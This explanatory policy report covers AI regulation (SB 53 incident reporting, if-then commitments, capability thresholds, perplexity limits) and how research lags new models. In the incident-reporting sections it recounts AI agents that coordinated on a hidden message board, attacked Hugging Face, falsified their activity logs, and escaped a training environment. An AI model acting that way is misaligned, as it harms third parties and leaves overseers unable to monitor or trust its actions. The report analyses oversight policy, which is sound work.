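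*The California Report* counts historical comparisons, simulations and red-teaming as evidence, along with observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. That prediction relies on settled physics, and AI has no comparably settled science.

The report's account of climate research is more useful. By the late 1970s, researchers at Exxon were modelling global warming, and 63% to 83% of the company's projections later proved accurate. Nobody could have known how accurate they were at the time, but academics had independently made similar projections, which was a good reason to take them seriously before the warming arrived. For language models, the equivalent would be separate teams predicting the same failure by different methods.

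Outside teams can do this only if developers let them. The report cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use. Many developers' terms of service also forbid the kind of testing that safety researchers do, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work, and both documents support that protection.

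### What the new rules have produced

California adopted part of this programme in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law's main concern is catastrophic risks, defined as those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the law includes the idea of marginal risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

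The published frameworks have already been useful to outsiders. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with its release of a coding model and alleged that the company had skipped safeguards it had promised, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. Whoever was right, the group needed the published framework to make the comparison. But the law does not prescribe what a framework must contain, as a California Assembly committee noted, so a developer can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

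Incident reporting failed its first big test when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the state law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company may therefore have to judge how much an incident raises that risk before it knows whether it must report, even though a report should help to answer that question.

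The state would have learned little even from a reportable incident. The law requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what regulators would need to know about the break-in, including how well the models were isolated, what instructions they had received and how long OpenAI took to notice.

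The public learned some of this from voluntary disclosure. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI published a technical report that traced the behaviour back more than two months before the attack. It also gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had discovered a hidden message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This is much better evidence than anything the reporting law has made public. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so they could not assess whether the company should have stopped the agents.

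New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident exactly as California does, so they would have had the same gap. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027 and has produced no reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Such a consensus would simplify compliance, but a badly drafted definition can also spread from state to state.

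The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply. Most of the safety information goes to officials in confidence. The training data summaries are public but contain little about harm, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much regulators have learned from the law.

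At the federal level, the United States has the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as telling companies to police themselves. In December, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Each also agreed to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The Accord has produced no findings so far, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

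Two developers have let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are too new to judge by results, although METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report already drew on examples that the public could not see. Inside access is probably the best available remedy for selective disclosure. But it makes evaluators dependent on companies that can decline to renew their access, which is a reason to require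 it by law.

### Burden, wider regulation and unread reports

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint about burden by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding measures on their list, such as risk assessments. This answers the complaint well for those developers, but less well for a small company that has promised nothing. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so it may be too small to matter.

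The design of a rule also affects how burdensome it is. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice soon after an incident and a full report once the company has dealt with it. They also warn that a company can avoid a duty to report the results of its risk assessments by assessing less. SB 53 is open to this problem because it requires summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. Minimum standards for the assessments would fix this but make the law more burdensome.

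Some companies fear that information rules will lead to wider regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Events since the Hugging Face break-in fit that description. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was already considering in September whether to make its Accord binding.

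Incident reports leave out the cases where a chatbot gives good advice, so they don't provide the balanced information that the reply depends on. Governments that require reports of harm should therefore also collect data on ordinary use, such as how many people asked a chatbot about urgent symptoms and what they did next. Casper and colleagues' proposal for monitoring after release could supply this data, but SB 53 does not require it.

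The complaint that nobody will use the reports is harder to answer. Under SB 53, the summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. The public will get anonymised totals of incidents once a year, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, had predicted this because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

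Outsiders have made more visible use of the information companies published than the state has made of the information it received in confidence. This is a reason to publish information unless doing so would help attackers or expose trade secrets. But publication does not oblige anyone to respond, and SB 53 would not require California to act on what it learned even if every developer reported fully and on time.

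## The case for agreeing in advance what evidence triggers action

SB 53 could have specified what California would do if a developer reported a particular finding. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment, and so far most have been made by companies about their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluator METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that adopted the idea.

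### Why people who disagree can accept the same commitment

Suppose one official thinks there is a 50% chance that a language model will be able, within three years, to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and another puts the chance at 1%. An adequate safeguard would cost developers $100 million. If the law requires it immediately, the sceptical official expects the money to be wasted. If the law requires it only once a model has the ability, the sceptic puts the expected cost at $1 million, plus the price of the tests, and the worried official expects the safeguard to be in place when it is needed. The sceptic also has to say what evidence would be enough, which supporters of waiting have often avoided doing.

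The officials still need to agree that the safeguard would be justified once the ability exists. Narayanan and Kapoor might not agree if the safeguard were a ban on open-weight models, because they think resilience is a better response. Someone who expects the tests to miss the ability, meanwhile, has no reason to wait for a positive result. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments are unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Agreement is also easier while the finding seems remote and nobody has to put the safeguard in place.

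### One commitment in full

Karnofsky calls a finding that triggers action a tripwire. His main example is finding that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, which he suggests might mean more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person he has in mind has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

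Nobody could permit a trial in which amateurs tried to make the real weapon, and laboratory trials with a harmless substitute are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 instead asked models questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are useful mainly for ruling out danger, because a model that fails easy questions is probably a poor adviser, but one that answers them may still be unable to help an amateur in a laboratory. Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to run the expensive trials or treat the tripwire as crossed. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests indicate that the ability is near.

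After a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire. An outside team could test the first safeguard by trying to get around it. Karnofsky expected companies to judge most other things themselves at first, overseen by their boards and external auditors, and wanted regulators to take over later.

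OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a commitment on cyberattacks that the company has applied in practice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) describes how it worked. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in two out of ten attempts, which no model released before 2026 had done. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, released it with extra safeguards and an access programme for trusted users, and published the test results.

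Anterola and colleagues consider this a functioning commitment, and it does have a finding, a threshold and a measure. OpenAI is the judge, and its leaders decide after a recommendation from an internal advisory group. The framework does not specify how many successes in ten attempts are enough. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

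### Whether companies have changed their thresholds

Companies have changed their thresholds as models approached them, and Anthropic is the clearest case. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as an ability that might need safeguards, but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category and weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were not ready. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues point out that the model met OpenAI's definition of High but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organisations, though it was free to decide otherwise, so the two companies' conduct differed less than their rules.

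Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covers significant help to expert teams making weapons that could be far deadlier than COVID-19. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken at face value. It called this reading too literal, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and expected to revise the wording. By then its policy had also stopped specifying in advance which test results would count as crossing the threshold. The policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. In April 2025 OpenAI also narrowed the list of dangers its framework tracks by removing persuasion.

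These changes do not prove that either company rewrote its rules to release a model. The early wording was vague, and Karnofsky had warned that the first commitments might look ill-conceived within a year or two. In 2025, both companies also added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, without clear evidence that their models needed them. Still, a threshold does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it after seeing its next model's results. One remedy would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change.

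*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that in 2020 people might have promised to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive or only pretended to share their developers' aims, and that models have since done this or nearly done it. Hindsight makes it easy to pick triggers that have already been met. Triggers also need precise wording, since people can argue indefinitely about whether a model that misbehaved in an artificial test "appeared to deceive".

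### Minimum viable evidence

Capability tests are of little use for many everyday harms, which depend on how people respond to a product. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who leads a technology research group at Cornell, proposed a different trigger in *Science* in 2025. Researchers often have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone may test a remedy. Orben and Matias proposed a lower threshold, which they call minimum viable evidence, at which tests of remedies could begin. According to the University of Cambridge, the threshold would be set by panels of affected communities, members of the public, or "science courts", which are groups of experts assembled to make rapid assessments.

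For the symptom chatbot, a panel might decide that a cluster of incident reports is enough to justify a test that shows the emergency number to half of the users. It might require a poor rating from doctors to justify testing a version that must ask about danger signs before reassuring anyone. It might require a trial that showed harm before testing, even in one region, a version that refuses to answer symptom questions. Another panel could require different levels of evidence.

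The threshold falls if a company obstructs or fails to support independent research and is secretive about its own safety tests. For example, if the chatbot's developer did not let doctors evaluate its replies, the panel could allow a test of the danger-sign version based on incident reports alone. Orben and Matias want to break a cycle in which companies underfund safety research, outside scientists don't have the data and money to establish causes in time, and governments then lack the evidence to regulate. Under their proposal, withholding data would bring action sooner instead of delaying it, as it does under a fixed threshold. Secrecy is weak evidence of harm, since a company may be protecting its users' privacy or its trade secrets, but a mistaken suspicion would lead to an unnecessary test rather than a ban.

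Testing remedies while still testing for harm also saves time. Suppose a trial of whether the chatbot keeps people at home takes two years, and a trial of the emergency number takes one. If the trials start together, the ministry learns whether the number helps after one year, rather than the three it would take if it insisted on proof of harm first. The trial of the number also provides some evidence about the harm. If people who see the number seek care more often, some users were staying at home when a line of text could have persuaded them to go. That would not show that the chatbot is worse than a search engine, but the ministry may not need to know that to keep displaying the number. A finding of no effect would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot might be harmless or nobody might have read the number.

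Only the developer can easily run tests that show different versions of a chatbot to different users. A company that obstructs research can therefore obstruct these tests, and a lower threshold of evidence will achieve little unless a regulator can order them.

### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds "expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues try to express both as expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

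They apply this to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, on the assumption that any paying customer can use it. They divide cybercrime into ten types, one of which is ransomware attacks and similar takeovers of large companies' networks:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Assumed |
| Extra attempts because of the model | 10%, or 5,000 | Assumed |
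| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60% | Six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network |
| Damage from each success | $4 million | Assumed |
| Extra damage a year | $12 billion | 5,000 × 60% × $4 million |

The ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year. To get below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what they would have under public release. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion from SB 53, but that law applies it to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes.

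Only one of the four inputs in the table comes from a test of the model, and that test had just ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%, which alone would put the extra damage between $5 billion and $18 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and get 8.4%. That would lower the estimate of extra damage from network takeovers to $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it.

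They chose the figures for attempts, success and damage without AI so that all ten types would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the annual damage from cybercrime. The range of that estimate is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation leaves out the model's value to defenders, which makes the harm look larger than it would be. It also leaves out the help existing attackers would get. If the model raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, the damage from network takeovers would grow by another $20 billion.

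The conclusion that public release would do more than $1 billion of harm a year is fairly robust, because it would be wrong only if the central estimate were nearly seventy times too high. A regulator would more often need to know whether limiting a model to vetted customers is safe enough. The preprint's estimate for that case is $0.32 billion a year, but nobody has measured how much exposure would remain after vetting, so the estimate relies on guesses of between 0.1% and 9%, depending on the type of attacker.

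Anterola and colleagues propose starting safeguards when a model can complete the whole simulated attack. By their method, a model that never completed it would still cause $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Someone who trusted the dollar figures would want safeguards much earlier. Anterola and colleagues reply that their threshold does not depend on those figures, because the first complete attack marks a real change in what models can do.

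The proposed test also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky result isn't enough, but with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement. The test can also miss a capability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Testers would need many more attempts. They would also need to give every model the same computing budget, because results keep improving as models use more computing power. The preprint found too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biological weapons.

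### A limit based on perplexity

A limit on general capability would not require anyone to calculate the harm from each kind of misuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before, and lower is better. A model that always narrowed the possibilities to four equally likely words would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

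Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

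Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly worse prediction score than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876, where lower is better) but scored much higher on an index of overall capability (149 against 137). Companies can also change their score by altering how they train a model or format the test. A limit on perplexity would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

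OpenAI's own record supports the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for following one company's models over time. Comparing companies is harder, partly because OpenAI measures its scores on its own internal source code, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. Competitors do not have that code, and if OpenAI shared it, they could train on it.

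Other measures are closer to the danger but harder for outsiders to check. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might have helped other developers.

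Anterola and colleagues suggest a measure that outsiders could mostly calculate for themselves. Safeguards would start if a company's models improved at five times their earlier rate for at least three months, as measured by a combined index of test scores. Mythos Preview, at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, would not have triggered them. However, a company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release, and the index would show an acceleration only after it had happened. Regulators could make gaming harder by using several measures and acting when any one crossed its threshold, but they would get more false alarms.

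### Enforcement, and harms that nobody listed

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve published policies had capability thresholds and eight stated when the company would halt development. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that in about two years governments might be able to write rules based on tested commitments. Those two years have passed, but Anterola and colleagues found no body able to enforce a common threshold. SB 53 holds developers only to the thresholds they set themselves. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to make voluntary commitments mandatory.

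Competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September after one of its AI agents escaped from a training environment, and that the company said it did so "at a real competitive cost". Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an exception for when a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. Companies may be more willing to sign with such an exception, but if they all have one, a single competitor that ignores the rules can release the others from their commitments.

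A commitment also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six abilities that might deserve advance preparation. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, would also help against dangers that nobody has foreseen, but safeguards that apply only on release could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. Karnofsky also thinks that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For example, the symptom chatbot could keep thousands of people from seeing a doctor without crossing any of the thresholds described here.

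Orben and Matias propose a partial solution, a public list that ranks possible harms before anyone has confirmed them. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains that people would report severe incidents to a central registry, and that suspected harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. The list would alert researchers and companies but oblige nobody to act. A government could commit to ordering a test of remedies whenever a suspected harm reached a certain rank. The list would still miss harms that people cannot see, such as a system charging one customer more than another.

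## Whether research keeps pace with new models

A commitment to act on a finding is of limited use if most people have stopped using the model studied. This happens often, because researchers need years to study how a chatbot affects people, and developers replace it within months.

### From grant application to law

Suppose a university team wants to test whether the symptom chatbot keeps people at home. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health normally arrives nine months or more after the application. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) puts the time from designing a randomised trial to publishing it at one to two years. About six months of that is the wait between submission and publication, based on the median that *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses for several fields.

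Somebody then has to combine the trial with other evidence, and a legislature has to act. California's SB 53 took effect 23 months after Wiener introduced its failed predecessor, SB 1047. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that developers supersede a family of models every six to nine months, which gives a rough idea of what the team's evidence would have to survive:

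| Stage | Duration in months | New model generations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| Trial, including peer review | 12 to 24 | 1 to 4 |
| Synthesis | 2 to 12 | 0 to 2 |
| Legislation | 23 to 51 | 3 to 9 |
| Total | 46 to 96 | 5 to 16 |

The stages can overlap. The Commission's proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. But legislation takes about half of the total time, so the delay would still be years even if research were instant. A regulator that already has the power to act can skip the legislative stage, which is another reason to agree on triggers in advance.

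Use of the models grows during the delay. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Models also keep changing. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists six companies that released or announced new models between 24 April and 16 July 2026. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months (reported in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). At that rate, the complexity would grow 11-fold to 64-fold during a two-year trial.

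### How far published studies trail the best models

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag in research on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and had an AI model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates. It selected 18,574 papers that had tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other areas. They scored models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Each paper's lag was the score of the best model publicly available at the time of its tests minus the score of the best model it tested.

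The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year and grew in every field examined.

The size of the gap depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the tests. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place six months before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may be more careful and choose newer models, but six months may also be too short an estimate. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a full year instead, the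 median for the whole collection fell to 3.83 points.

What to fix depends on how long before publication researchers test models. If they typically test a year before, they start fairly close to the frontier, and most of the lag comes from the wait to publish. If they test six months before, they start well behind the frontier. The total lag on publication day is close to 15 points in either case.

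Many papers name the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5. Accounting for when OpenAI changed the model behind that name lowers the median to 9.01. They also compare every paper with the best model available, which many people never use. A study of a cheap model may be current for people who use the free version of a chatbot. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat the analysis with affordable models but lacked the historical prices, so the lag behind the models people actually use, which is more relevant to everyday harm, is unknown.

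Readers often cannot tell which model a conclusion applies to. In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusion was about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Among papers on models that can reason step by step before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts mentioned whether reasoning was switched on. For example, an official who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small model with reasoning switched off.

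Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, and they point out that findings from older models can still be correct. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested older models than papers with positive ones. Outdated research can therefore mislead both supporters and opponents of restrictions.

### Forty studies checked by hand

Iacono examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how many days the newest model in each had been available when the study came out. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The figure for the remaining study, a laboratory report, was 49 days. One journal article appeared three days after its acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old.

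In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model had a public successor from the same family by the time the study appeared. Only three studies clearly reran some or all of their tests on a successor. A fourth added a newer model late in the work but didn't present it as an update. Only seven studies gave a label precise enough, such as a dated version number, for readers to know exactly which model produced the results.

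These figures describe only the 40 studies Iacono picked, not the whole field. He chose them to cover a wide range of subjects and methods, without a fixed search procedure, and no second person checked his coding. He used ChatGPT to help find candidates, and every study he included had tested an OpenAI model. He produced the paper in two days, partly to show what is possible with ChatGPT's help. The paper is valuable because all 40 entries are public, so anyone can correct them.

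### Slow research or old models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 papers on language models in medicine and found a similar trend. The newest model named in a paper's title or abstract was on average four months old at publication in early 2023 and 18 months old by mid-2026. The median age was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints, so the strongest evidence about cause concerned some of the oldest models.

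One study attributes the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the length of the research. In 62% of the trials, the newest model named belonged to a family with no release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other research. If this explanation is right, researchers could avoid much of the lag by choosing a newer model at the start.

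The evidence for this is weak, however. Only 22 trials tested a model family still under development. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also dated each model by the latest release in its family at the time of publication, not the release the researchers used. If a team began a trial with the first GPT-4 in 2023 and published in 2025, this method would date its model by the latest GPT-4 release, and the measurement would leave out most of the time the trial took. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4. A slow trial is also more likely to finish after development of its model's family has ended, and would then count as a poor choice of model. Slow trials and poor choices of model probably both contribute, and this study cannot separate their effects.

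### Which findings age quickly

A finding can outlast the model that produced it. Iacono proposes sorting claims by how much they depend on the current system. Applied to the symptom chatbot, his categories look like this:

| Finding | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|
| The chatbot misses one urgent case in ten | Quickly, because a new model may score very differently |
| It refuses to discuss doses of painkillers | Quickly, because the developer can change this without a new model |
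| It makes most of its mistakes when users leave out a symptom | Unpredictably, because the pattern may persist after the error rate falls |
| People who trust its replies put off seeing a doctor | Slowly, because this depends on people as well as the model |

Capability scores can change a lot from one model to the next. On a test of repairing real software, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions like those its users ask. These are the company's own figures, and other test conditions also changed, so they do not measure the effect of the model alone.

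Refusals are even less stable. Anthropic disclosed that when a request to its model Fable 5 triggered a safeguard, an older model, Opus 4.8, might answer instead. Researchers who recorded only the product's name would not know which model had replied or refused, and the company could change this routing at any time.

Findings about trust, learning and work generally last longer because human habits change more slowly than software. For example, researchers in an Oxford trial attributed much of the wrong health advice people received to how they asked their questions, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By the time of the article, OpenAI had replaced one of the trial's three models, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT. People probably still describe their symptoms badly, though a better model might ask for the missing details. Findings about office workers who draft emails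 with a chatbot may likewise apply poorly to workers whose AI agent handles the whole correspondence.

Iacono proposed these categories, but nobody has tested whether claims go out of date in this order. The categories still suggest that a ministry should not dismiss a study just because it is old. A trial of whether students learn less when a chatbot does their homework may still be useful after three years, even though a table of refusal rates may be wrong within three months.

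### When old evidence overstates or misses a harm

Suppose the symptom chatbot wrongly reassured 10% of people with urgent symptoms in a trial, but its successor wrongly reassures only 5%. A ministry that relies on the trial will overestimate the danger and may ban a product that is now safer than the alternatives. But the new chatbot may also remember earlier conversations, and some users may rely on it so heavily that they stop seeing a doctor. The trial could not have detected this, because the old chatbot had no memory.

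The second kind of error is especially likely with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can do harm that a system that only answers questions cannot. Agents were the fastest-growing subject in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' collection, but only seven of the 678 papers on them reported a randomised, controlled or prospective study.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee less total harm if the number of users is growing as fast as ChatGPT's did in 2025.

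Governments usually can't guess whether a new model is safer or more harmful than earlier ones, so someone has to test it. Without testing, a government could miss new harms by assuming the model is safer, or restrict an improved product by assuming it is worse.

### Preprints and reruns

Posting a preprint saves about six months by avoiding the wait for peer review. Funding and recruitment still take time, however, and the paper may still concern an old model. Three of the preprints in Iacono's collection appeared on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old. Preprints also lack peer review's independent check on methods. The legal scholar Julia Powles told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because the only other checks on AI systems are internal to the companies. A ministry could use a preprint to decide whether to add the emergency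 number, but wait for reviewed work before imposing a ban.

Rerunning part of a study on a newer model is a more promising remedy. Iacono suggests that researchers choose in advance a few cases to repeat when a successor appears. For written cases, this could be done in days, and the results would help a panel using GRADE decide how far to lower its rating of evidence about the older model.

Retesting a new chatbot only on the cases the old one failed can hide new failures. Suppose the old chatbot failed 100 of 1,000 cases, and the new one corrects 60 of those but fails 80 that the old one got right. Researchers who retest only the original 100 failures will find 40, although the total has risen to 120. A fair rerun therefore also needs a random sample of the cases the old chatbot got right.

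A trial involving people is harder to repeat. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable component, so that participants always use the current version. The trial would measure the effect of consulting whatever chatbot is on the market, which is often what a regulator wants to know, but it would reveal little about any single version. If three versions replaced one another during the 60,000-person trial described earlier, each would have about 10,000 people per group, and the chance of detecting a harm of the same size in one version would drop from four in five to just over one in three. Orben and Matias propose running the trial of a remedy at the same time as the trial of the harm, which would save more time.

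Gringras and Salahshoor want every paper to state the exact model version tested, whether reasoning was on, and how far the conclusion extends, which would take about two sentences. They also want funders to pay for access to current models, since academics with small budgets may otherwise test whatever is free.

Governments can also delay a model's release. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that assessors could test its capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July. A pause of weeks is long enough to test capabilities, but a trial of how the model affects people would take much longer.

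### Reviews and reports that update more often

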